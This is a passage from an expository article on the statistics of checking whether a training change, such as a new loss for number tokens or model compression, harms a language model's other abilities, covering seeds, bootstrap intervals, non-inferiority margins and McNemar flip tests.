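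With three seeds, pairing narrows the confidence interval only if the correlation is above roughly 0.58. Three pairs provide only three differences from which to estimate the spread, so the interval's multiplier rises from 2.78 to 4.30. Sharma's statement that any positive correlation narrows the interval is almost exactly true with 22 seeds, but not with three.

*The Token Before the Value Is the Key* (2026) seems to fall just short of that. It compares a standard language model with a modified version, SoftPrior, at two sizes with three seeds each. For the smaller model, pairing reduced the SD of the difference in perplexity from 2.25 to 1.55, which implies a correlation of about 0.53 if the first figure is the SD without pairing. The paired interval is ±3.85, while an unpaired one would be about ±3.6. One of the smaller models had a perplexity of 39.5, so a change of nearly 10% could have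 gone undetected.

The paper therefore reports no statistically significant change in overall perplexity. But perplexity on text that requires recalling something from nearby context got worse in all six pairs, three at each size. If increases and decreases were equally likely, all six pairs would change in the same direction about one time in 32. So an overall score can be too noisy to show a consistent loss on one kind of text.

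Runs with the same seed can drift apart because training amplifies small disturbances. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the SD of final loss for groups of five models with 300 million weights each. It was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 when only the weights varied, and 0.0072 when only the order did. If the variances of the two sources added, varying both would have given an SD of about 0.0105. Varying either one alone seems to be enough to produce most of the spread. A new loss term also disturbs training at every step, so it may undo much of the benefit of a shared seed.

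Two runs of the same arm with the same seed can produce very different results. In *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali*, a second run of one model with seed 42 suddenly diverged, its validation loss jumping from 1.46 to 6.99, although the first had not. The researchers excluded the second run under a rule they acknowledge writing after seeing its test scores. In a no-harm check, excluding failed runs can hide harm if the new training method makes such failures more common.

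Arms that share a seed may also see the training examples in different orders. If one arm draws extra random numbers, for example to decide which parts of the model to switch off, every later draw from the same generator changes. Researchers can avoid this by saving the initial weights and the order of the examples and loading both into each arm. They should also choose between a paired and an unpaired analysis before seeing the results, because picking the narrower interval afterwards overstates the evidence.

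### The same questions in every run

More seeds give a better estimate of how a training method performs on one set of questions. They don't show how it would perform on other questions of the same kind, because every run is tested on the same set. If that set happens to contain few questions that the new method handles badly, the average score will look good however many seeds are used.

Researchers often use a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty due to the choice of questions. They draw a new set of the same size from the existing questions, allowing repeats, and recalculate the difference between the arms. They repeat this thousands of times and use the SD of the recalculated differences as the estimated SE.

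*Neyshekar* (2026), a study of Persian speech recognition, reports this uncertainty separately from the spread between seeds. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* does the same, and its authors do not interpret differences that neither kind of interval supports. *When Stillness Looks Fake* (2026), on detecting faked videos, combines the two:

SE² = V + SD₁² / 3 + SD₂² / 3

Here V is the bootstrap variance of the difference, and the other terms come from three seeds in each arm. The sum slightly overstates the uncertainty because chance variation on individual questions is counted in both parts. In the earlier two-arm example, the SDs were 0.5. If the choice of questions adds an SE of 0.8, the total SE is 0.90. Training 30 models per arm instead of three would reduce it only to 0.81, so the effort would be far better spent on adding new questions.

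When questions come in groups, the bootstrap also has to resample whole groups. *Neyshekar* has test recordings from only 30 speakers, so it adds intervals based on resampling whole speakers. In a reading test with several questions per passage, the equivalent is to resample passages.

Even a large test does not remove the need for several training runs. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of a model that repairs faulty programs, trained on the same data but with different objectives. In about 9,090 paired comparisons, the version with the new objective repaired more programs, and the probability of such a result by chance was below 10⁻²⁸. That figure applies only to those two trained models, so it does not show whether other training runs would give the same result.

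Zhang and colleagues therefore trained two more models per arm and tested all six on programs with a single error. After one round of repairs, the success rates were 0.189 ± 0.006 and 0.139 ± 0.0003, where ± is the SD over seeds. The interval for the gain runs from 0.035 to 0.065, so the result also holds across seeds. They also note that every model in one arm beat every model in the other. With three runs each, complete separation in either direction would occur by chance one time in ten, so the ranking alone is weaker evidence than the size of the gap.

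Whether the seed or the choice of sentences adds more uncertainty varies from case to case. *From transcription to semantic corpus analysis* (2026), which covers models for Latin texts, reports seed SDs of about half the width of its bootstrap intervals, which is about two SEs. For a single run, the seed therefore added roughly twice as much uncertainty as the choice of sentences.

### What a single run can support

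Repeating every experiment often takes too much compute. One of the three-billion-parameter runs by Yamaguchi and colleagues took about 1,136 GPU hours, and their experiments at that size used about 1.07 trillion tokens in total. At the same rate, two more seeds for every experiment would have taken about 116,000 extra GPU hours. Instead, they repeated only the two arms their conclusions relied on most.

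This is a reasonable compromise, but they chose that pair partly because it had shown the largest gain at that size. An unusually large first result is probably partly luck, so the two new seeds are the fairer test. Their gains of 1.9 and 1.7 suggest that luck played little part.

With one run per arm, the SD can't be calculated and has to be taken from similar experiments. If the SD is well known and the runs are unpaired, the scores must differ by about 2.8 SDs before the 95% interval excludes zero. If the SD comes from three runs, the threshold is about 6.1 SDs. In one of the single-run comparisons by Yamaguchi and colleagues, which used a model with one billion weights and a different mixture of training text, the warm-up lowered the average score by 0.5 points. If the SD there were 0.25, as in the repeated runs without the warm-up, the drop would have to be at least 0.7 points to establish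 harm. The result neither shows that the warm-up did harm nor rules it out.

An SD over checkpoints is a poor substitute for one over seeds. Yamaguchi and colleagues also measured how well the models could repeat a list of nouns from earlier in the text, using a loss for which lower is better. The loss changed by −0.073 with the first seed and by +0.014 with the second. The first seed's SD over checkpoints was 0.024, so its result alone would look like a clear improvement.

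A single run can still reveal severe harm. Ren and colleagues trained Granite-4.1-8B-Base, another company's model, once on their mathematics data. Its IFEval score fell from 55.2 to 42.3 and had not recovered by the end of training. The largest SD in the three Qwen3 runs on this test was 2.6 points, which gives an interval of 11.2 points to either side. The loss of 12.9 points is therefore probably real, unless Granite varies more between seeds than Qwen3 does. By the same calculation, an unchanged score from one run would prove little, because the interval around it would still include a loss of 11 points.

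## How can a test show that any harm is smaller than a stated size?

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, which researchers keep unless the data make it implausible. In a comparison of two arms, the null hypothesis is usually that their true average scores are equal. The test gives a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. By convention, a p-value below 5% counts as significant. Researchers who report "no significant difference" have therefore only failed to disprove the null hypothesis, which is the usual result of a small, noisy experiment.

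A non-inferiority test takes as its null hypothesis that the change lowers the score by at least a stated amount, rather than that it has no effect. This amount, called the margin, is the largest loss the researchers are willing to accept. If the data make a loss that large implausible, the researchers can claim that any harm is smaller than the margin. Noise makes this claim harder to support, because a noisy experiment cannot rule out a large loss.

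### The same data under both tests

In the earlier example, with three runs per arm and an SD of 0.5, the changed arm scored 0.2 points lower. The usual test gives p = 0.65, which a paper could report as no significant difference. A non-inferiority test with a margin of one point gives p = 0.06 and narrowly fails. With a margin of 1.5 points, it gives p = 0.017 and passes.

A confidence interval gives the same results. The 90% interval for the change runs from −1.07 to +0.67 points, and the test passes if the interval's lower end is above minus the margin. Researchers use a 90% interval because it leaves 5% at each end, and only the lower end matters here.

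An equivalence test also has to rule out a large gain. The standard method is two one-sided tests (TOST). The null hypothesis of one test is that the loss is at least as large as the margin, and the null hypothesis of the other is that the gain is at least that large. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning experiments*, show that both tests reject their null hypotheses exactly when the 90% interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin.

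A claim of no harm needs only a non-inferiority test, which checks that any loss is smaller than the margin. The choice of test matters in *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (2026), which measured whether a model keeps its accuracy when another model challenges its answers, with a margin of 0.05. For the trained model, the interval for the change in accuracy ran from −0.015 to +0.061. This passes a non-inferiority test but would fail an equivalence test, because the possible gain exceeds 0.05. The base model's interval, from −0.288 to −0.135, fails both.

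A statistically significant difference can also be too small to matter. *MoE-Sieve* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a partial version over eight paired seeds. On HellaSwag, the two versions of a Qwen model differed by 0.73 points, a significant difference (p < 0.001), but they were equivalent within one point. On Spider, a database-query test, the two versions of another model differed by only 0.30 points, which was not significant (p = 0.77), but the results did not establish equivalence even within two points.

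### Choosing the margin

The margin is a judgement about how serious a loss would be and how much benefit the change brings, so no formula can set it. Medical researchers have long had to make the same choice. *DETECT-3B-Omni is Agnostic of Content and Demographics* (2026) describes a trial of lower doses and shorter courses of amoxicillin for children with pneumonia. The doctors set a margin of eight percentage points. The difference was 0.1 points, with a 90% interval from −3.8 to +3.9, so the reduced treatment passed because the whole interval was within the margin.

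Some machine-learning papers base the margin on a similar trade-off. Knopov compared two ways of training image models and chose a margin of 0.01 on a quality scale from 0 to 1, judging that a smaller gain would not justify the more complicated method. *When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026), an audit of a system in which language models share their internal states, uses a margin of 2.8 points, the overall gain claimed for that system. A no-harm check could likewise base its margin on the benefit of the training change. If a new loss improves arithmetic by three points, a five-point margin on reading would be hard to defend.

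Other justifications are weaker. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) sets its margin at three points out of 100, partly because this is about 0.2 standard deviations of the scores, but that doesn't show that users would accept the loss. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) uses a margin of five points, which equals the smallest effect that a rival explanation would predict. Its authors acknowledge that passing the test is therefore compatible with that explanation.

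Researchers have to fix the margin before they see the results, because otherwise they can pick one just wide enough to pass. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026) shows how much this choice can matter. The paper compares ten pairs of language models that route tokens differently. Five pairs were equivalent within a cross-entropy margin of 0.02, and all ten within 0.03. *PRISM* (2026) uses a seven-point margin that a reviewer suggested after the authors had inspected the main results, so they label that analysis exploratory.

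When no one has fixed a margin in advance, researchers can still report the smallest margin that the data would support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does this to avoid choosing a threshold. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) calls such figures exclusion bounds, because they rule out larger effects but do not establish that smaller ones are harmless.

The Number Token Loss check had no margin, but its published figures give a rough bound on the harm. Rounding could hide a loss of almost 0.01 in token accuracy, and the uncertainty from three runs per arm could add about 0.009. The check therefore rules out a loss of more than about 0.019, or 5% of the score, on this one dataset. The same bound is about 15% of the BLEU score, because that score is much lower.

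### How many runs a margin requires

Suppose each arm has k runs and the SD between runs is the same in both. The standard error of the difference is SD × √(2/k). To pass a non-inferiority test, the observed change has to lie at least 1.645 standard errors above minus the margin, which limits the risk of wrongly passing to 5%. If there is no true loss, this happens 80% of the time when the margin equals 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. Power is the name for this probability of success. Solving for k gives

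runs per arm = 2 × (1.645 + 0.842)² × (SD / margin)²

With an SD of 0.5 points and a margin of 0.5 points, the formula gives 12.4, so each arm needs about 13 runs. This uses the normal approximation, and estimating the SD from the same runs adds about one more run per arm. Equivalence requires more runs because the data must also rule out a gain larger than the margin, so 1.282 replaces 0.842 in the formula.

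| SD between runs | Margin | Runs per arm, non-inferiority | Runs per arm, equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 13 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 50 | 69 |
| 1.7 | 1.0 | 36 | 50 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many runs. The last row uses the median SD from the fine-tuning experiments in *PARETORSI-GYM*. With an SD that large, few teams could do enough runs to establish a one-point margin. The small run counts in the top row are too low, because Knopov and Shvai advise at least five runs per arm, below which the normal approximation is unreliable.

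These figures assume no true loss. If the true loss is half the margin, the required number of runs roughly quadruples, from 13 to 50 in the second row. Pairing seeds can reduce the number of runs if the arms' scores are strongly correlated.

The usual three runs are far too few when the margin is as small as the standard deviation. A harmless change would pass the non-inferiority test only about 27% of the time. The usual test for a difference would be even less useful, because it would miss a true loss as large as the margin about 84% of the time.

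Knopov and Shvai found the same problem in Knopov's earlier experiment, which had two runs per method. Simulations based on the observed variation showed that, even if the methods were identical, the experiment had about a 3% chance of establishing equivalence and would have needed 12 runs per method for an 80% chance.

They also calculated how many runs a test would need, using 25 copies of BERT, each pretrained with a different seed. On MNLI, where the SD was 0.2 points, five runs per arm would be enough for an equivalence margin of one point. On RTE, a similar test with only 277 questions, the SD was 6.1 points. A one-point margin would take 636 runs per arm, and even a five-point margin would take 27.

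The SD must be estimated, and a small pilot tends to underestimate it. In a collection of 1,000 image models, Knopov and Shvai ran pilots of five runs per arm, calculated the size of the main experiment from each pilot, and then drew new runs. They aimed for 80% power but achieved 60% to 66%. Planning with a cautious upper estimate of the variance raised power to between 78% and 80%, but required about 50% more runs.

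### Comparing answers item by item

Extra training runs are expensive, but researchers can often learn more from the runs they have by comparing the two models question by question.

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon paper at the ICLR conference, applies this idea to models altered to run faster. Most of these models are quantized, meaning they store or process numbers with fewer bits. The method needs only a record of which questions each model answered correctly, so it works equally well for comparing two training arms.

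The table shows one of their comparisons, between the original Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and a version that runs attention, the step that draws on information from earlier tokens, in 8-bit arithmetic.

| | Altered model right | Altered model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 9,487 | 1,241 |
| Original wrong | 1,042 | 13,512 |

The original model answered 10,728 of the 25,282 questions correctly (42.43%), and the altered model answered 10,529 correctly (41.65%). The gap of 0.79 points comes entirely from the flips, the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. There were 1,241 losses, which only the original got right, and 1,042 gains, which only the altered model got right.

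If the models are equally good, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain. The exact one-sided McNemar test uses this assumption to calculate the probability of at least as many losses as the researchers observed. With eight losses among ten flips, the probability is 56 / 1,024, or 5.5%. With 1,241 losses among 2,283 flips, it is 0.0017%, so luck is a very poor explanation for the excess of losses.

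The flips also determine the standard error. Score each question as +1 for a loss, −1 for a gain and 0 otherwise. The average of these scores is the drop in accuracy. Squaring them gives 1 for every flip and 0 for everything else, so the average square is the flip rate. If there is no true difference, the mean is zero, and the variance of a single score is simply the flip rate. For an average over N independent questions,

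variance of the accuracy difference = flip rate / N

A common mistake is to add the variances of the two accuracies as if each model had answered its own set of questions. If both models are 50% accurate, this gives a variance of 0.5 / N for the difference, whereas the paired calculation with a flip rate of 10% gives 0.1 / N. The mistaken standard error is √5, or about 2.2, times too large, and can make real harm look like noise.

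The number of questions needed to detect a loss follows from the same reasoning as the number of runs:

questions = (1.645 + 0.842)² × flip rate / loss²

Detecting a loss of half a percentage point with 80% power takes about 25,000 questions if 10% of answers flip. Treating the models as independent would raise that to about 124,000. The same formula, with the margin in place of the loss, gives the number of questions needed to pass a non-inferiority test when there is no true loss.

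Many checks use far fewer questions. In the experiment on protein models, two of the trained models disagreed on about 13% of 350 MMLU-Pro questions. At that rate of disagreement, a true loss would have to be about five percentage points for the check to detect it 80% of the time.

Kübler and colleagues suggest saving time by removing questions that rarely flip. They ran the original model ten times on the 12,032 MMLU-Pro questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 that it always got right or always got wrong. Removing these nearly halved the test but kept 86% to 89% of the flips caused by two kinds of compression. Removing them is riskier when testing a training change, because the change could damage abilities tested by questions the original model always got right.

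### What the Amazon study found

The full set of 25,282 questions covers six benchmarks. Kübler and colleagues first changed only how they ran the 8B model. They repeated the same command, switched to different software, used one chip instead of eight, and used an older type of chip. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of answers flipped, because small rounding differences can change an output. Losses and gains nearly balanced, and the test detected no harm in any of the four cases.

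They then tested 13 compressed versions of four models. The table gives a selection, with p-values for all questions combined.

| Model | Change | Drop in points | Flip rate | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B | 4-bit weights | 1.73 | 12.6% | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 8B | 8-bit attention | 0.79 | 9.0% | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 8B | 8-bit weights and activations (FP8) | −0.04 | 8.7% | 0.60 |
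| Llama 70B | 8-bit weights and activations (INT8) | 0.61 | 4.2% | below 0.0001 |
| Llama 70B | 8-bit attention | 0.29 | 4.2% | 0.025 |

The 70B models answered 20,282 questions, because a formatting problem made the mathematics benchmark unusable for them. The study's abstract emphasises that the method can confidently attribute a drop of 0.3% to real degradation. But the evidence for that case is fairly weak, and much less convincing than the evidence for the larger drops. With 17 comparisons, one p-value of 0.025 could easily arise by chance. At that flip rate and number of questions, the test would also miss a true 0.29-point loss about a third of the time.

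### Several tasks at once

A change may damage one ability without affecting others, so Kübler and colleagues propose three ways to combine benchmarks. One of them, the pooled rule, adds up the losses and gains across all benchmarks and runs a single McNemar test. It works best when the harm is spread evenly, but a large benchmark with no harm can hide a lot of harm on a small one.

The largest-drop rule instead picks the benchmark with the strongest sign of harm. For each benchmark, it subtracts the gains from the losses, divides by the square root of the number of flips, and then takes the highest result. A computer simulates fair coin tosses for all six benchmarks many times to find how often the highest result would be at least that large by luck. The table shows the calculation for 8-bit attention in the 8B model.

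| Benchmark | Questions | Losses | Gains | Standardised drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (hard mathematics) | 5,000 | 448 | 347 | 3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 479 | 393 | 2.9 |
| BBH (varied reasoning) | 5,761 | 250 | 234 | 0.7 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 1,192 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| IFEval | 541 | 23 | 23 | 0 |
| MuSR (reasoning about stories) | 756 | 16 | 20 | −0.7 |

Most of the harm was to MATH and MMLU-Pro. The simulated p-value for the largest drop is 0.0009.

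Fisher's rule combines the p-values of separate benchmarks, so several weak signs of harm can add up to a significant one. It adds the logarithms of the p-values, multiplies the sum by −2, and compares the result with a standard distribution. For example, two independent benchmarks with p = 0.08 each give a combined p of 0.039.

These rules can disagree. When only the 8B model's weights were in 8-bit form, the overall drop was just 0.11 points, and the pooled rule gave p = 0.21. But GPQA had 17 losses and 4 gains, so the other two rules each gave p of about 0.013. Kübler and colleagues count a model as degraded if any of the three rules gives p below 0.05. This could raise the false alarm rate to as much as 15%, although it was usually lower in their simulations.

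For a non-inferiority claim, the risk is instead that a harmless change will fail. A claim that a change harms none of six abilities requires passing all six tests. If each test has 80% power and the results are independent, a harmless change will pass them all only 26% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take nearly twice as many runs or questions per test.

### Scores that are not simply right or wrong

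One model's summary may get a ROUGE score of 0.31 and the other's 0.28, so counting flips would discard the size of the difference. Kübler and colleagues use a permutation test for such scores. It takes the difference between the models' scores on each item, reverses the signs of a random selection of these differences, as if the models' labels had been swapped on those items, and averages the results. If the models are equally good, the real average difference should look like one of the averages produced by repeating this shuffle.

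Suppose the original model scores 0.3 and 0.2 higher on two items and 0.1 lower on a third. These three differences can have eight combinations of plus and minus signs, and two of them give an average at least as high as the observed one. The p-value is 2 / 8, or 25%. With thousands of items, the software samples random sign patterns instead of trying them all.

They tested this on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, scored with a version of ROUGE. Compressing the 8B model to 4-bit weights lowered its score from 59.2% to 55.3%. The permutation test gave p = 0.00001. Marking each answer right if it scored above 0.5 and wrong otherwise gave weaker evidence, p = 0.042, because it discarded most of the information in the scores.

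The same test would also work for the BLEU and ROUGE scores in the Number Token Loss check. Like the bootstrap, though, it would have to treat all the questions about a passage as one group. The McNemar test cannot do this because it treats every question as independent.

### Counting flips instead of accuracy

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, proposed using the flip rate to judge compressed models. In their experiments, accuracy mostly stayed within two percentage points of the original model's, while up to 13.6% of answers flipped.

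Losses and gains balance this well even though a right answer has several ways to go wrong and a wrong one has only one way to become right. Dutta and colleagues attribute this to the model's confidence. Wrong answers are more often close calls between two options, so they change more easily. After 4-bit compression of a 70-billion-weight Llama model, for instance, 13.2% of the wrong MMLU answers changed, compared with 5.0% of the right ones. More than a third of changed wrong answers typically become correct, which roughly makes up for the losses.

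Dutta and colleagues argue that these flips reflect real damage to longer answers. On MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part conversations that GPT-4 graded, all six compressed versions of the 70B model scored lower than the original, by 0.2 to 0.6 points on a ten-point scale. But some smaller models scored up to 0.35 points higher after compression, which they attribute to noise in the grading. Noise of that size could also explain some of the drops. Dutta and colleagues describe flips as a warning that behaviour has changed, and the change may or may not lead to visible harm.

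Kübler and colleagues reply that flips also occur when nothing has been lost, as their repeated runs showed. In their first results table, two versions of the 8B model had almost the same flip rate, 8.7% and 9.0%, but only one had lost accuracy. The INT8 and 8-bit-attention versions of the 70B model both had significant drops in accuracy, but their flip rates of 4.2% were below the 5% at which Dutta and colleagues call flips significant. This reply is convincing on whether a model has got worse, because that depends on the direction of the flips, which the flip rate ignores.

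The flip rate is still useful when the new model must behave like the old one. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) cites stored answers and software tests that expect identical outputs as examples. However, the flip rate needs a baseline. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026) describes work by Blagojevich and Sunderland that counts only the flips beyond those caused by restarts and software changes. For a new training objective, a sensible baseline would be the flip rate between two control runs with different seeds.

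### What a passed McNemar test leaves open

The McNemar test is designed to detect harm, so passing it does not show that harm is absent. In the IFEval comparison above, the two models had the same score, with 23 losses and 23 gains. But with 541 prompts the standard error is 1.25 points, so the data cannot rule out a loss of up to 2.1 points. For the 8B model's INT8 version, the drop over all 25,282 questions was 0.02 points, and the same calculation rules out losses above about 0.3 points.

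*Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) makes this objection to relying on the McNemar test and measures how often it matters. Singh collected 1,707 comparisons between compressed models and their originals from public test records. In the older and larger part of the collection, 4.9% of the comparisons could establish equivalence within two points, 26.5% showed a significant difference, and about 69% could do neither. Of the 145 comparisons with identical scores, 128 still had flips.

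Singh also gives the number of questions needed to establish equivalence within two points, for example 2,164 for MMLU at a typical flip rate. That many questions gives 80% power for a one-sided non-inferiority test, but only about 60% for the equivalence test Singh describes, which needs about 3,000 questions to reach 80%.

Even an ideal comparison of two models' answers measures only the difference between those two models. That may be enough for deciding whether to release one of them, but a claim about a new training loss also has to account for variation between training runs with different random seeds. In simulations by Knopov and Shvai, 95% intervals based only on the choice of test items contained the true difference between two training methods as little as 53% of the time. Adding runs did not help, because the intervals still left out the variation between runs.

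Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, accounts for uncertainty from both seeds and questions. Yuan trained a four-billion-weight model on preferred and rejected answers about company filings, using eight seeds, and compared the results with the starting model on three tasks of 160 questions each. A task counted as unharmed only if two 90% intervals for the change in score, one based on seeds and one on questions, were both within five points of zero. At least seven of the eight runs also had to be within five points individually.

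| Task | Change | Interval from seeds | Interval from questions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting details | −0.6 | −2.1 to +1.0 | −1.8 to +0.9 | Equivalent |
| Writing tool commands | −3.5 | −4.6 to −2.5 | −5.3 to −2.0 | Not established |
| Sorting queries by type | −30.2 | −35.7 to −24.7 | −34.9 to −25.5 | Not equivalent |

The tool-command task would have passed if the test had accounted only for variation between seeds. It failed because a few questions accounted for many of the errors, so a different set of questions could have shown a larger loss. Attributing any of these losses to the training objective would still require a control arm.

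### How often do papers state a margin?

Papers still rarely state a margin. Singh examined 17 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original, 16 of which met the study's rules. None stated a margin in advance, and ten used only words such as "negligible". *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) reports that papers on making image models forget selected categories typically judge by inspection that results are similar. Yuan knew of no earlier study of preference training that used a preregistered equivalence test as its main check of ability.

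At least four papers from 2026 do apply a margin to the training or design of language models.

| Paper | What it compares | Margin | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan | Model before and after preference training | 5 points | 1 of 3 tasks equivalent |
| *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* | Accuracy with and without a challenge | 5 points | Trained model passes, base model fails |
| *MoE-Sieve* | Partial and full fine-tuning | 1, 2 and 3 points | 4, 5 and 6 of 6 comparisons equivalent |
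| *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* | Ways of routing tokens | 0.02, 0.03 and 0.05 in cross-entropy | 5, 10 and 10 of 10 pairs equivalent |

Yuan fixed the five-point margin before six of the eight runs, and *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* fixed its margin before the runs that it applied to. Yuan says the five points are a researcher's judgement and not based on an external standard. Five points is a wide margin for a check on general ability. A model that fell from 75% to 70.1% on a reading test would be within it, despite making about a fifth more mistakes.

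## What have the checks found when the loss function was changed?

Researchers who test a new loss on ordinary text mostly report little or no harm. In the cases below, the worst damage came from training only on arithmetic with standard cross-entropy. The newer losses caused much smaller changes, if any, but the tests were often limited, and two of the papers on losses for numbers include no test of ordinary text.

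### Training on nothing but sums

Sharma and colleagues trained BERT on about 41,000 sums with the answers hidden, going through the set 60 times, then tested it on GLUE, an older set of nine language tasks. The table adds five tasks to the two given earlier. GenBERT is an earlier arithmetic model whose training included a million synthetic text examples to preserve its language skills.

| Task | Starting model | Sums, cross-entropy | Sums, changed loss | GenBERT |
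|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does a passage answer a question?) | 90.55 | 50.53 | 91.54 | 90.83 |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 65.34 | 47.29 | 65.70 | 67.86 |
| QQP (do two questions mean the same?) | 90.61 | 70.49 | 90.96 | 90.78 |
| SST-2 (is the sentiment positive?) | 91.62 | 88.07 | 92.37 | 91.51 |
| WNLI (what does a pronoun refer to?) | 56.33 | 56.33 | 56.18 | 55.63 |

Training with plain cross-entropy reduced scores on QNLI and RTE to about the level of guessing, but lowered the score on SST-2, a sentiment test, by less than four points. A team that had tested only sentiment would have seen only a mild decline. Sharma and colleagues warn that a model trained to answer arithmetic questions may still do well on other question-answering tests, such as SQuAD and DROP, and recommend testing a wide range of tasks.

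They describe WNLI as the one task on which performance did not suffer, and suggest that it depends on different weights from arithmetic. A simpler explanation is that BERT never learned the task, so it had no skill to lose. A score of 56.33 is what a model gets on this small test by always giving the more common answer.

The near-chance scores may also overstate how much BERT forgot. Researchers normally train BERT further on each GLUE task before testing it. If Sharma and colleagues did this, a score at chance means the arithmetic model failed to learn the task from many new examples. That is serious damage, but it may depend on the settings used for the further training, and a lower learning rate might have raised some of the scores.

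For their penalty on moving weights that matter for language, called elastic weight consolidation, they estimated each weight's importance, F, by running the original BERT on Wikipedia text and averaging the squared gradient for that weight. The penalty is

λ₂ × Σ ½ F(i) × (w(i) − w₀(i))²

where w₀(i) is the weight's original value and w(i) its current one. Suppose two weights have importances of 10 and 0.1, and each moves by 0.2. Before multiplying by λ₂, the first adds 0.2 to the penalty and the second only 0.002, so training can change the second weight much more freely.

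This penalty probably also accounted for most of the improvement in arithmetic. On sums with larger numbers than those in training, accuracy was 7.2% with cross-entropy alone, 9.7% with the number term added, and 19.4% with both the number term and the penalty. On numbers within the training range, adding only the number term slightly lowered accuracy, from 96.6% to 95.7%.

The evidence for restored language skills comes from two seeds, which is enough to show that the changed loss prevented a 51-point collapse on MNLI, but not enough to resolve the smaller differences. With two runs, the 95% interval extends about nine SDs to either side of the mean, or 1.4 points on MNLI and almost 14 on RTE. GenBERT's scores also show that mixing in text can prevent most of the damage, although its score on the grammar test CoLA was 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the starting model.

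### Smooth MMD

Zuo, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Numerical Prediction in LLMs via Smooth MMD Alignment*, propose a different penalty for wrong digits. For each digit, they take the probability the model gives it and subtract the probability it should have, which is 1 for the correct digit and 0 for the rest. Calling this error r, the main part of the loss is

Σ K(i, j) × r(i) × r(j), with K(i, j) = exp(−(i − j)² / 8)

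where the sum runs over all pairs of digits. K is 1 for a digit paired with itself and falls towards zero as the two digits get further apart. If the correct digit is 4 and a model gives it a probability of 0.6 and puts the other 0.4 on 5, the two errors nearly cancel and the term is 0.04. With the 0.4 on 9 instead, it is 0.31. A second part of the loss discourages errors that jump sharply between neighbouring digits. The default weight is λ = 3, and the whole addition is zero wherever the correct token is a word.

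The text check used one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, with ordinary cross-entropy as the control arm.

| Test | Cross-entropy | Smooth MMD | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAMSum, ROUGE-1 | 51.90 | 51.36 | −0.54 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-2 | 27.33 | 26.79 | −0.54 |
| SAMSum, ROUGE-L | 43.49 | 43.01 | −0.48 |
| MMLU | 61.32 | 61.32 | 0 |

ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both summaries, with gaps allowed. Zuo and colleagues describe the ROUGE scores as very close, and the gap is small in practice. For 20-word summaries, a drop of 0.54 in ROUGE-1 means roughly one fewer matching word in every nine summaries. But all three scores fell, and without repeated training runs we can't tell whether the new loss or the seed was responsible. The agreement between the three scores is little extra evidence, because they are calculated from the same summaries.

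The MMLU result is more reassuring. Its published uncertainty of ±0.39 is close to the standard error expected from 14,042 questions, so it reflects the choice of questions, not variation between training runs. If the two models gave different results on 5% of the questions, equal scores would rule out a loss of more than about 0.3 points for this pair. Another pair trained with different seeds could differ by more.

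This check also avoids a weakness of the Number Token Loss check, which tested arithmetic and text in different models. Zuo and colleagues ran MMLU on the same models they had trained on GSM8K, where the new loss raised accuracy from 55.0% to 57.8%. However, they trained for only five passes through about 7,500 problems, using LoRA with the original weights frozen. A loss that does no damage under those conditions could still do some in pretraining.

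### The scale of the penalty

Zuo and colleagues also trained their models with the Number Token Loss, which lowered accuracy on mathematics in several cases. The table shows the change in accuracy from ordinary cross-entropy, in percentage points. SVAMP is a set of word problems that the models did not train on.

| Model | Number tokens | GSM8K | SVAMP | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0 to 9 | +0.9 | +3.4 | +1.4 |
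| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0 to 9 | +1.2 | −8.8 | +0.2 |
| SmolLM3 3B | 0 to 999 | −3.7 | −5.3 | −1.9 |
| Llama3 8B | 0 to 999 | −7.6 | −4.7 | −3.0 |

With the Number Token Loss, all six scores fell in the two models whose tokenizers store numbers up to 999 as single tokens, while five of six rose in the models that split numbers into digits. The size of the penalty is a likely reason. If the model gives the correct token, 12, a probability of 0.99 and puts the remaining 0.01 on 900, cross-entropy is only 0.01. The Number Token Loss multiplies that 0.01 by the distance between the two numbers, 888, which gives 8.9, and the weight of 2.0 used here doubles that to 17.8. A small error in probability can therefore dominate training. Smooth MMD raised all twelve scores, and its main part, which can never exceed 2, is 0.0002 in this example.

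A paper from another group fits this explanation. In *DEL*, Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) applied the Number Token Loss over the ten digits only, so no distance could exceed 9. The average score on seven mathematics tests rose by 0.5 to 2.2 points in all five models they trained. Neither paper reports repeated runs for these comparisons, and scale alone cannot explain the results, because a model with single-digit tokens dropped 8.8 points on SVAMP. Still, the weight of 2.0 came from trials on Qwen models with single-digit tokens, so it may not be safe with a different tokenizer. The text check of the Number Token Loss also used single-digit tokens, so it provides little evidence about the loss in a model like Llama3.

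### Number losses without a text check

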